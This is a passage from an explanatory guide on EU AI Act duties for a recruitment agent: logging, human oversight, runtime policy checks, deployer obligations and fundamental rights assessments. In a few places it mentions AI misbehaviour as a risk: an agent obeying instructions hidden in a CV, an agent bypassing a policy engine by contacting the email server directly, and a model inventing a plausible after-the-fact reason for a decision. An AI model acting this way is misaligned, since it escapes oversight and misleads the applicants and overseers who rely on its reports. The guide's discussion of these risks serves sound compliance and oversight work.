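The Act requires evidence about both the provider's organisation and its product. EN 18286 covers the organisation, which is unusual for a harmonised standard. The Commission's checklist says that harmonised standards should set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. An exception is hard to avoid here because Article 17 regulates the company. But a provider that follows EN 18286 perfectly still has to show that its agent meets Articles 9 to 15.

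A certificate has a formal role in the Act's conformity assessment only if a notified body issues it. These certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and can be renewed. The Utrecht company does not need one because it may assess its own recruitment agent. A private auditor may offer to certify the company against EN 18286, and an outside check could reveal weaknesses. But the presumption of conformity comes from following the standard, so the company does not need the auditor's certificate to get it.

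### How much do the usual documents prove?

When a hospital asks for proof that a recruitment agent complies with the Act, the supplier will often send whatever documents it already has. The table ranks five common ones by how much they help show that the finished agent complies.

| Document | What it attests | Who checked it | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent evaluation | Test results for one version under stated conditions | An outside tester, often paid by the supplier | The dates of the tests |
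| 2. ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation has an AI management system that meets this international standard | A certification body | Usually three years, with yearly checks |
| 3. SOC 2 report | Controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, matters such as privacy | An independent accountant | One date (Type 1) or several months (Type 2) |
| 4. Signature of the GPAI Code | The model provider has promised to follow the Code | Nobody before signing; the AI Office supervises afterwards | From the date of signature |
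| 5. Supplier questionnaire | The supplier's own answers | Usually nobody | The date of the answers |

An independent evaluation comes first because it is the only one of the five that measures behaviour. It is direct evidence for Articles 9 and 15 if the testers used the finished agent, with its real tools and realistic applications. Many evaluations cover only the underlying model. A good result may justify choosing that model, but it is weak evidence about an agent that adds prompts, a calendar and an applicant database. The hospital should also ask who chose the tasks and whether the supplier could keep bad results out of the report.

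An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is easy to overrate because the standard is specifically about AI. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for supporting Article 17, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the aims of the management system. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which organisations usually apply to their own objectives. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. If the agent wrongly rejects applicants who never find out, the harm to them counts in full under the Act, but a company could rate the threat to its own objectives as low.

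The certificate still has some value. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society, and a certified company can reuse that work in its risk file. It will also have document control and internal audits. The hospital should read the scope statement, since a certificate may cover only one office or product line. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside auditor gives a company no presumption of conformity, but correctly applying EN 18286 can, even without an outside audit.

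A SOC 2 report follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and was not designed for the AI Act. A Type 2 report is more useful than a Type 1 because the accountant tests whether the controls worked over a period. It can support the cybersecurity part of Article 15, for example by showing that only authorised staff could change the software. But even if every control worked all year, the agent could still follow an instruction hidden in a CV. The hospital should also read the exceptions the accountant found and check whether the report leaves out subcontractors, because the company that runs the model may be one of them.

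A model provider's signature on the Code concerns its duties under Articles 53 and 55. It would rank first as evidence of whether the Californian developer complies with those articles. For the recruitment agent, it mainly indicates which documents the Utrecht company should be able to get from its supplier.

A questionnaire comes last because it adds no outside check, but it is often the easiest way to find better evidence. Asking for the latest bias test report, with the agent's version number and the number of applications tested, is more useful than asking "Do you test for bias?" because it is much harder to answer without having done the work. The hospital can also write the answers into the contract, so that a false one becomes a breach.

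The order in which to read the documents depends on the claim being checked. A hospital worried about stolen applicant data would read the SOC 2 report first. For every document, it should check whether the product, version and period covered match those of the agent it is about to use. A supplier with all five documents still has to complete the conformity assessment and sign the declaration of conformity once the high-risk rules apply.

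## What must be logged, and can logs prove human oversight?

Certificates and test reports describe an agent before a customer starts to use it. To find out why the agent rejected a particular applicant, the hospital and the Utrecht company need its logs, the records it makes automatically while it runs. The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can produce logs and people can oversee them. For recruitment agents, these duties start on 2 December 2027.

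### What the Act names and what it leaves open

Four articles matter most, and Osborne Clarke reproduces their current wording. The July 2026 amendments changed only Article 72.

| Article | What it names | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Automatic recording of events, to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale and let deployers monitor the system | Which events and details to record |
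| 14, human oversight | Five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do | How many people, how much time, and which actions need approval |
| 19, retention | At least six months, for logs under the provider's control | How much longer the intended purpose requires |
| 72, monitoring after sale | A documented system and plan for collecting and analysing performance data | Which data, how often, and which results call for action |

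A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For a recruitment agent, the Act lists no fields and only requires a level of traceability that suits the agent's purpose. Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to explain, where relevant, how customers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

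Under Article 14, whoever oversees the agent must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias), interpret that output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the agent safely. The provider can build measures for this into the agent, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or both. For example, the Utrecht company can add a button that holds back an email, but only the hospital can give its recruiters enough time to use it.

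The article requires that people can oversee the agent effectively, but it does not expressly require anyone to approve each decision. Its rule that two people must confirm a result applies only to remote biometric identification. The European Commission has to write guidelines on these requirements, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave that subject for later.

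### How long to keep the logs

The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The provider's duty to keep documents for ten years does not cover operating logs. The Utrecht company has to keep only the logs it controls, and which logs those are depends largely on where the agent runs. The hospital has a similar duty for the logs it controls.

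The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from keeping data that identify people for longer than they need them. The AI Act, as amended by the Regulation of July 2026, leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two exceptions. A log of a rejected application must therefore satisfy both laws.

The GDPR's general rule probably does not shorten the six-month minimum, because a provider needs to keep the logs that long to comply with the AI Act. The rule does limit what the provider puts in the logs and how long it keeps them after the six months. The duty to keep a log entry does not justify copying a whole CV into it. But if the entry only refers to the CV and the hospital deletes rejected applications after a month, nobody can later check what the agent read.

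Six months may also be too short. An applicant whom the agent rejected because of her age might not suspect this until a year later, when other applicants complain. The hospital would then have no record to support or refute the claim. A draft European standard on logging would require the provider to keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed, if an identified hazard could cause irreversible harm.

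One solution, from *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), is to separate the record of checks and decisions, which auditors can use widely, from the content of each step, which only people investigating an incident may open. The Utrecht company could keep version numbers and decisions for longer than the text of applications, and use applicant numbers instead of names. Numbered entries are still personal data if someone can link them to an applicant, so the company should write down why it needs each part of the log and when it will delete it.

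### What the draft standards add

The draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, is part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It refers to a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, available in Europe as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A provider would probably need both. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the international draft had reached its final-draft stage and the European draft had reached public enquiry.

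prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging, though an earlier version also covered transparency and human oversight. Oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which DIN, the German standards body, published as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard, only six months before the rules for recruitment take effect.

prEN 18229-1 defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The account must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent's log would therefore have to identify the version in use.

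The European draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. If a recruiter should have approved an email but never responded, the missing response may need a log entry.

The international draft states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The European draft accordingly includes a section on continually reassessing which events to log. This is sensible for an agent that gains new tools after launch, and the provider should record when and why it changed the list of logged events.

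### The record of one rejection

On 14 March 2028, the Utrecht company's agent reads an application for a nursing post. It searches the nursing register, finds no entry for the applicant and drafts a rejection. A recruiter approves the draft and the agent sends it. The log might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 11:05 | Act, by implication |
| Input | Application 417 for nursing vacancy 22 | Act, by implication |
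| Tools called | CV reader, nursing register, email | Act, by implication |
| Outcome | Applicant rejected, email sent | Act, by implication |
| Model and prompt version | Agent 3.2, model release of 10 January, prompt 14 | Draft standard |
| Person's decision | Approved | Draft standard |
| Person notified | Recruiter 7 | Good practice |
| Person's reasons | "Not in the nursing register" | Good practice |
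| Permission used | Email applicants for vacancy 22 | Good practice |
| Risk level | High on the company's own scale, because the email ends the application | Good practice |

The Act does not name any of these fields for recruitment. The first four follow from its purposes, because without them the hospital could hardly discover that the agent was rejecting qualified nurses. The version number arguably does too, since logs under the Act are meant to help identify substantial modifications, but prEN 18229-1 is clearer about that field.

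The recruiter's decision is in the second group because ISO/IEC 24970 lists human oversight as a trigger for a log entry. It also lists user requests and their outcomes. The final standards may require some of the fields the table marks as good practice.

The recruiter should write the reasons. If the agent fills in the field and the recruiter only confirms it, the entry mainly shows what the agent concluded.

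### Could the recruiter have stopped the email?

In May, the applicant complains. She is in the nursing register, but under her birth name. The hospital now has to explain whether a person could have prevented the mistake.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test, called a criterion of evidentiary adequacy, for whether a log can help answer such questions. The test applies to yes-or-no questions about particular events. The log must connect each event to the relevant legal category, for instance by marking a message as containing protected data. It must also record the relationship on which the answer depends, such as who had authority at the time or whether one piece of information came from another.

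According to Janssen, a human's ability to intervene depends on having the authority to do so and enough time to act. An ordinary log shows that the agent acted, but not that anyone could have stopped it. Making the log tamper-proof does not help, because it only protects the information already in the log.

The record of the rejection passes the first half of the test, since it identifies the email as the rejection of an applicant. It fails the second half because it contains only one time. The agent might have alerted the recruiter 20 minutes before sending the email, or two seconds before, with the approval arriving afterwards. Nor does the record show that Recruiter 7 was entitled to refuse. The company would need to add four facts:

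- the agent notified the recruiter at 10:44
- the recruiter approved the draft at 11:04
- the agent could not send the email before then
- the recruiter had authority to refuse it that morning

The hospital could then show that the recruiter had 20 minutes in which to stop the email.

Article 14 requires that effective oversight be possible. Janssen argues that a log can satisfy the recording duty in Article 12 and still provide no evidence of this, but does not claim that Article 12 requires logs detailed enough to provide it. The argument seems right, although the gap between the two articles may be smaller than Janssen suggests. Article 12 requires logs that help deployers monitor the system, so a log with too little detail to show whether anyone could intervene may not fully satisfy Article 12.

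The criterion is close to a truism, because nobody can establish a fact from a record that lacks the necessary information. Janssen accepts that it would be trivial if companies' existing logs contained the necessary labels and relationships. Other records could also supply facts missing from the log. Staff rotas and access settings could show who had authority, provided the hospital kept the versions from 14 March.

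The criterion is still useful before launch. The Utrecht company can list the questions an authority is likely to ask, give a sample log to someone who did not build the agent, and see which ones that person can answer.

Janssen plans an experiment along these lines in which three panels of experts will consider the same cases. The first panel will see only a log of actions, times and permissions. The second will also see where information came from, and the third will see all of this plus the legal labels. The main measure is the proportion of questions each panel answers correctly. If the first panel does as well as the third, the criterion is either wrong or trivial. Janssen has not reported any results yet.

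Passing the test would not prove that oversight was good. The recruiter may have had 20 minutes for the decision but spent two seconds on it. The test also excludes questions that require statistics on many decisions, such as whether the agent treats older applicants fairly.

### Checking rules before the agent acts

Kaptein and colleagues propose checking an agent's actions against rules while it works, because two steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful in sequence. For example, a recruitment agent may be allowed to read an applicant's disability notes to arrange an accessible interview, and also to email managers. If it emails a manager straight after reading the notes, it may disclose the disability. Ordinary permissions would not prevent this, because the agent is allowed to take each step.

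In their design, a policy engine, which is software separate from the agent, receives each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Each rule takes into account which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it wants to do next, and relevant facts about the organisation's other agents. The rule then produces a number *p* between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the action would break it. The engine combines the numbers from all *n* rules into one score:

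*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Depending on the score, the engine allows the action, pauses it to ask a person or give the agent further instructions, or blocks it and ends the task.

For each step, the engine can store the agent's identity, its earlier steps, the proposed action, the score, the engine's decision and the version of the rules. The same inputs always produce the same score, so an auditor can repeat the calculation. The record also includes actions that the engine blocked, such as sending an email, and these records are better evidence that a control works than a written policy against such actions.

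One of the paper's example rules prevents a high-risk agent from taking any external action unless a human approval appears among its earlier steps. For the rejection email, this would show that an approval came before it was sent. But the rule as written checks only that an approval exists, not what the person approved. If the agent handles 50 applications in one task, approval of the first email could allow it to send the other 49 without further approval. The Utrecht company should therefore tie each approval to one applicant and the exact text of the message.

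The scores are less reliable than this kind of yes-or-no rule. Kaptein and colleagues present a concept without experiments. Their example system comes from Kyvvu, a company two of them are affiliated with. It treats scores as indications of severity because nobody has yet checked them against actual violations. The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the rules' risks are independent. Many small risks can also add up to a high score. Twenty rules that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64, which might block an action that no single rule would block.

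The engine must also be impossible to bypass. An agent that can write and run code might contact the email server directly, so the company would have to confine that code to an environment the engine controls. If the company uses another firm's agent and receives only its logs, it can check afterwards whether the agent followed the rules but cannot prevent a violation.

### When approval has to come first

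Kaptein and colleagues conclude that review after the fact cannot satisfy legal requirements that demand prevention. Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks, but it allows oversight to vary with the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. Review after the fact can be enough if someone will notice a mistake in time and can undo it.

Article 14 requires people to be able to override or reverse the agent's output. They can reverse a calendar entry the next morning, but they can stop an irreversible action only before it happens. Advance approval is therefore the natural way to comply when an irreversible action could cause serious harm. An email confirming receipt of an application is also irreversible, but it does not need approval because it is harmless.

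| Agent's action | Can the hospital undo it? | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|
| Booking an interview | Yes | Check a sample afterwards |
| Ranking applicants | Yes, until a recruiter relies on the ranking | Check before shortlisting, including applicants near the bottom |
| Rejecting an applicant | Often only until someone else gets the job | Approve before the email goes out |
| Sending an application to another employer | No | Approve beforehand, or remove the permission |

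Rankings need particular care because mistakes in them are easy to correct but hard to notice. A recruiter who looks only at the top ten candidates will not see a nurse whom the agent wrongly ranked fortieth.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts certain decisions based solely on automated processing, is another reason to have a person decide on rejections. Nannini and colleagues include it among the rules that apply to recruitment agents. If a recruiter approved every rejection without looking at the application, the hospital would have a weak argument that a person was involved.

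A compromise is to delay each rejection by a day and send it unless a recruiter objects. This gives recruiters a chance to intervene, but the absence of an objection is poor evidence that anyone reviewed the rejection. This approach suits actions with moderate consequences better than rejections.

Kaptein and colleagues point out that sending every action to a human reviewer for approval may satisfy the letter of Article 14's human oversight requirement while defeating its purpose. A recruiter who has to approve 400 actions in two hours has 18 seconds for each.

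### Showing that reviewers did more than click

The provider can produce some of this evidence before sale. The Utrecht company could ask recruiters who have never used the agent to find and correct mistakes, and record how many succeed and how long they need. The results would help the company set a maximum number of approvals per hour in the instructions for use. It should also test the stop function in the middle of a task, since an agent that has already contacted six of ten applicants must not leave the other four without an answer.

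The hospital and the provider need measurements from actual use to learn how the hospital's recruiters behave in a busy week. Evidence gathered before sale does not show this, and neither will Janssen's experiment, which tests experts who read logs rather than reviewers who approve actions.

Time spent is the easiest measure, but it is only useful for detecting very fast approvals, because a page may stay open for ten minutes while the recruiter gets coffee. A record of whether the recruiter opened the application and the register entry before deciding is more informative. In the nurse's case, a recruiter who opened the application might have noticed that it listed two surnames.

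The number of times recruiters overrule the agent is hard to interpret without knowing the agent's error rate. Suppose tests show that 2% of the agent's proposed rejections are wrong, and recruiters approve 500 in a row. If the error rate is the same in practice and errors are independent, the chance that all 500 were correct is less than one in 20,000, so the recruiters almost certainly missed mistakes.

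Planted errors provide more direct evidence. Over several months, the hospital could mix 50 fictional applications with wrongly proposed rejections into the normal workload and block the emails from being sent. If recruiters catch 45, their observed detection rate is 90%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 78% and 97%. The hospital should also plant correct rejections, because a recruiter who overrides every proposed rejection would catch every error.

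A second recruiter can also judge a sample of applications without seeing the agent's proposal. If the first recruiter agrees with the agent much more often than the second does, automation bias is a likely explanation.

All these measurements are personal data about the recruiters. The hospital can often report them by team instead of by individual, and should tell staff in advance what it records. Recruiters who expect punishment for every missed error may start refusing good proposals to protect themselves.

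### Using the logs after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to keep checking whether the agent complies with the Act for as long as it is in use. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data, not just wait for complaints. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the Utrecht company needs it before the agent goes on sale.

The Act originally required the Commission to prescribe a template for the plan by February 2026. The July amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. That is only three months before the rules for recruitment start, so the company should draft its plan earlier and revise it if necessary.

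A useful plan would state each measure, its value at the conformity assessment and the result that would trigger an investigation. For the recruitment agent, the measures could include the share of proposed rejections that recruiters overturn, emails sent to the wrong person, blocked actions, differences between groups of applicants and the detection rate for planted errors.

The company should compare new results with the original values as well as the previous month's. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent's behaviour can drift in small steps that each seem acceptable. If the rejection rate rises by one percentage point a month, the increase never exceeds a two-point limit on monthly changes, but after a year the agent rejects 12 more applicants in every hundred.

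The provider may not have the data it needs. If the agent runs on the hospital's servers, the logs are there too. Article 72 allows the provider to use data from deployers, but does not itself give the provider a right to copy the hospital's logs. The supply contract should therefore entitle the provider to monthly figures for each measure, and to individual records when it investigates a fault or a serious incident that it may have to report.

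Where relevant, the analysis must also cover how the agent interacts with other AI systems, which may require logs from several companies. For each result that exceeds a limit, the company should record the date, the agent and model versions, what it found and what it changed. If it changes nothing, it should record why and who decided.

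## What must a company that only uses an agent keep?

As a deployer, the hospital that buys the Utrecht company's recruitment agent has to show how its own staff use the agent. It doesn't need a technical file or a conformity assessment. Article 26 contains most of the duties for deployers of high-risk systems. The July 2026 amendments did not change the article's wording, but they require the Commission to issue guidelines on it.

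For the uses listed in Annex III, these duties start on 2 December 2027. Some deployers will be exempt for longer, because the exemption for systems already on the market covers all "operators", including deployers. According to a recital of the amending Regulation, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on the market. A private clinic that starts using the agent in 2029 could therefore rely on the exemption if the Utrecht company sold the same agent before December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. The clinic would need dated confirmation of both facts from its supplier. Few agents will stay the same for that long. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

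### Article 26, duty by duty

The duties in the table come from Osborne Clarke's text of the Act. The article rarely specifies a record, so the second column shows what evidence would be convincing.

| Duty | Record that would prove it | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | The current instructions, with the settings and staff rules that implement them | The supplier updates the instructions and nobody checks the settings |
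| Assign competent overseers | Names, training, authority to refuse, and working time set aside | The named overseer has no access to the agent |
| Use relevant, representative input data | A list of the data sources the hospital controls, with dated checks | The agent reads an outdated vacancy text |
| Monitor the agent | Dated results and reports to the provider | Staff correct mistakes one by one and nobody counts them |
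| Suspend use if a risk appears | Times of discovery, decision, shutdown and notifications | Scheduled tasks keep running |
| Keep logs under its control for at least six months | A successful test retrieval of an old log | The logs sit with the supplier, who deletes them |
| Inform workers and their representatives | A notice dated before first use, with its recipients | The notice omits a function the agent gained later |
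| Inform people affected by decisions | The text of the notice and proof of delivery | Applicants who come through a job board never see it |
| Register the use (public authorities only) | The entry in the EU database | Nobody checks whether the provider registered the agent |

Instructions for use can set limits that are easy to break in a busy week. If the Utrecht company allows at most 20 approvals per recruiter per hour, the hospital needs records of approval times to show that it stayed within the limit, because a policy that repeats the limit is weak evidence that recruiters followed it.

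Overseers must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who needs a manager's permission to refuse the agent's proposal lacks the necessary authority. The employer can write the right to refuse into the job description, but an example of a recruiter using it would be better evidence.

The duty on input data applies only as far as the deployer controls the data. The hospital controls its vacancy texts and selection criteria, but not the national nursing register. If it gives the agent the CVs of ten successful nurses as examples, and all ten nurses trained in the Netherlands, the examples are probably not representative of its applicants. It is less clear what the hospital controls when the agent finds its own sources. The hospital arguably controls a web search that it could switch off, so it should record why it left the search on.

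If the agent runs on the supplier's servers, the hospital may control no logs and so have none to keep. It would then comply with Article 26 but be unable to investigate an applicant's complaint. The contract should let the hospital export complete logs, and the hospital should test the export before the first complaint arrives.

### When to stop the agent

If the hospital has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the agent and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against applicants can qualify.

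The duty to suspend covers risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. If recruiters caused the problem by ignoring the instructions, the hospital has breached a different duty and has to correct how it uses the agent. The hospital often won't know the cause at first, so it makes sense to stop the agent before investigating.

Closing the agent's window may not stop it, because an agent can have scheduled tasks, unsent messages and its own email account. The hospital should practise a shutdown before launch and record how long it took to revoke each permission, which tasks remained unfinished and who took them over.

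Monitoring can include checks for discrimination. Article 4a permits, but does not require, the hospital to use sensitive data such as ethnicity for these checks. Age is not one of the GDPR's special categories, so the hospital can compare rejection rates by age without relying on Article 4a, though the GDPR's other rules still apply.

Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law, and they keep the logs with the documentation that law already requires.

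### Telling workers and applicants

An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. A deployer whose Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. The hospital must give outside applicants the second notice, and must give both notices to a nurse who applies for an internal vacancy.

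Article 26 does not prescribe a form for either notice, but national law may. The Act also lets member states keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers, so the hospital should check whether it needs its works council's consent. It should keep every version of the notice with a description of what the agent did at the time. Otherwise, it may struggle to show that a notice from 2027 covered a function the agent gained in 2028.

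### Who must assess the effect on fundamental rights?

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

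A supermarket could use the recruitment agent without a FRIA. The hospital probably needs one even if it is private, because Recital 96 mentions healthcare as an area in which private organisations provide public services. Article 27 refers to the kind of organisation that deploys the system and does not limit the duty to systems used in the public service. This weakens the case of a private hospital that could argue it provides a public service only when it treats patients, not when it hires staff.

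The assessment has six parts:

| Required content | What the hospital could write |
|---|---|
| The processes in which it will use the agent | Nursing vacancies, from receipt of an application to shortlist or rejection |
| Period and frequency of use | Every working day for two years, with about 5,000 proposed rejections a year |
| People and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, including those with foreign diplomas or changed surnames |
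| Specific risks of harm to them | Wrongful rejection, age discrimination, disclosure of a disability |
| Human oversight | A recruiter opens the application and approves each rejection |
| Measures if a risk materialises, including governance and complaints | A named contact, a second review and a search for similar cases |

The deployer must take the provider's information into account when it describes the risks. Suppose the instructions for use state that 2% of the agent's proposed rejections are wrong. With 5,000 proposed rejections a year, the hospital should expect about 100 to be wrong. If recruiters catch 90% of those, about ten applicants will still be wrongly rejected each year. An authority can compare these figures with the hospital's later results, which would not be possible if the assessment only called the risk low.

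In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) or on an assessment by the provider. The Utrecht company can describe its agent's known weaknesses, but it does not know the hospital's applicants or complaints procedure.

The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results of the FRIA and include the completed template. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment before use begins. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the template. A submitted FRIA therefore shows which risks the hospital had considered by a certain date, but not that it judged them correctly.

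### Combining it with the data protection assessment

The hospital will probably also need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the GDPR requires when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. Article 26 requires deployers to use the provider's instructions when they prepare it. Under the original Article 27, the FRIA had to "complement" the DPIA. The amended version lets a deployer refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA.

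A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) both describe the process, the risks and the safeguards. A DPIA must also consider whether the use of personal data is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27 does not list. A FRIA must state how often the deployer will use the system and how people can complain, which many DPIAs omit. The hospital would normally keep the DPIA on file, but the results of the FRIA go to an authority, so any passages copied from the DPIA into the FRIA need to make sense on their own.

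The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, shows how one file can serve both purposes. The 64-page document starts with a shared description of the data, the AI system and the organisations involved, followed by a check of whether each assessment is necessary.

The template also has a heading for the opinions of the people whose data the organisation uses. Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone, but *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note for EU-funded researchers, includes participation in the assessment method. Consultation could be useful. A few nurses who had changed their surnames might have warned the hospital that the agent would not find them in the nursing register.

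### The Commission's draft template

On 16 November 2026, the Commission published a draft questionnaire for the FRIA. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The questions follow the order of Article 27(1), so the six parts in the table above are a reasonable outline for a first draft of the assessment.

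The template comes with a notice explaining which deployers need a FRIA, when they must carry it out and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had asked the Commission for guidance and for meaningful public consultation on the template. The consultation is open until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to apply by 4 December 2026 to test the draft on one of their own systems.

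Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it. The Commission also plans an online version on its information platform for the Act. A hospital that starts now will probably have to transfer its answers to the final form. In the meantime, it can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide is mainly for public authorities and divides the work into five phases.

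There is little reliable evidence on how many deployers are ready for these duties. FRA based a 2025 report on interviews with providers, deployers and AI experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, and on interviews and focus groups with people whose rights AI may affect. Such a study can identify the difficulties organisations face, but not the share of them that is prepared. The interviews also took place before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025.

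### Assessing an agent whose uses change

Article 27 requires a description of a known process, how often the system is used and the group of people affected. This is easy to provide for an agent that handles only nursing vacancies. For an agent that takes on whatever tasks staff give it, all three may vary with the task. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act tacitly assumes AI systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and clearly divided responsibilities, and that agents strain all three assumptions.

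The rule on updates helps only partly. The FRIA duty applies to the first use, and the deployer must update the information if it "considers" that one of the six parts has changed. Taken literally, this would mean that a hospital that never checks what its agent does never has to update anything. An authority is unlikely to accept that reading, because Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the agent.

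A better approach is to describe the agent's use within limits and reopen the assessment whenever one of these events occurs:

- the agent gets a new tool or data source
- another department or a new type of vacancy starts using it
- the number of decisions exceeds the estimate by more than half
- the error rate or the share of overruled proposals leaves the expected range
- the provider changes the instructions for use

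For each event, the hospital would record the date and either update the FRIA or briefly explain why no update was necessary. It would have to compare the FRIA regularly with the agent's logs and permissions to detect these events. If the hospital gives the agent a purpose the provider never intended, such as choosing which temporary staff to dismiss, updating the FRIA is not enough, because the hospital could become the agent's provider.

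### AI literacy after the amendments

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies, whatever an agent's risk class. It requires providers and deployers to support the development of AI literacy. Until July 2026, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they could. According to a recital, that stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

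The duty also covers non-employees who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf, such as recruiters from a temp agency. The measures must take into account people's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people affected by the system. A useful record would list who works with each agent, what guidance they received and when, and which version of the agent it covered. The Commission must publish practical examples, and the AI Board must adopt recommendations. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that member states shared their experiences with AI literacy at the Board's meeting on 18 November.

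The amendments did not relax Article 26's stricter requirement that people who oversee a high-risk system have the necessary competence. A general course on chatbots may help the hospital comply with Article 4, but the hospital would still breach Article 26 if a recruiter who oversees the agent completed the course and could not interpret the agent's ranking.

### Explaining a decision

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

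The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right. The GDPR entitles people to information about the logic behind certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 can also help when a person was involved in the decision, such as when a recruiter approved an applicant's rejection.

The amendments postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III, but Article 86 is in another chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In practice, applicants can hardly use it yet, because the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 and the exemption for older systems also covers the Act's other duties.

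A good explanation gives the applicant enough detail to spot a mistake. The rejected nurse should learn that the agent searched the register under her current surname, found no entry and proposed rejecting her, and that a recruiter approved the rejection for that reason. She can then point out that she is registered under her birth name. Telling her only that "several factors" influenced the decision would not help her.

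To write such an explanation, the hospital needs the agent's proposal, the information it relied on, the selection criteria and the recruiter's own reasons. It should also keep the applicant's request and its own reply. The hospital can't rely on asking the agent months later why it rejected someone, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original decision. Article 86 sets no deadline for requests, so an applicant may ask for an explanation after the six-month minimum for keeping logs has passed.

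### If the agent is not high-risk

A company that uses an agent only to summarise meetings has few duties under the Act beyond AI literacy, the prohibitions and, for some uses, Article 50. Articles 26, 27 and 86 do not apply, so the Act does not require the company to keep logs, assess the agent's impact on fundamental rights or explain individual decisions. The GDPR may still require records if the agent handles personal data.

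A company will find it harder to prove later that nobody used the agent for a purpose on the high-risk list. The inventory, the classification memo and the saved instructions and access settings show what the company intended and what it allowed the agent to do. To show how staff then used the agent, it also needs to check regularly what tasks they gave it, and to record any forbidden use and how the company responded.

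Random checks can reveal common uses but often miss rare ones. If the company reviews 300 random tasks and finds no listed use, it can be 95% confident that listed uses make up less than about 1% of all tasks. At 50,000 tasks a year, there could still be almost 500 of them. The company should also search for tasks that involve CVs, performance reviews or credit applications. This is worth doing even if the agent cannot open the applicant database, because a recruiter can still paste in a CV.

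The company should tell staff about these checks in advance. It also has to make sure the task records are kept, since the supplier of an agent that is not high-risk may delete them after a few weeks. If a check shows that HR used the agent to summarise CVs in March, the company should record how many applicants were affected, whether the summaries influenced any decisions and when it stopped the practice.

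## What must people be told when an agent deals with them?

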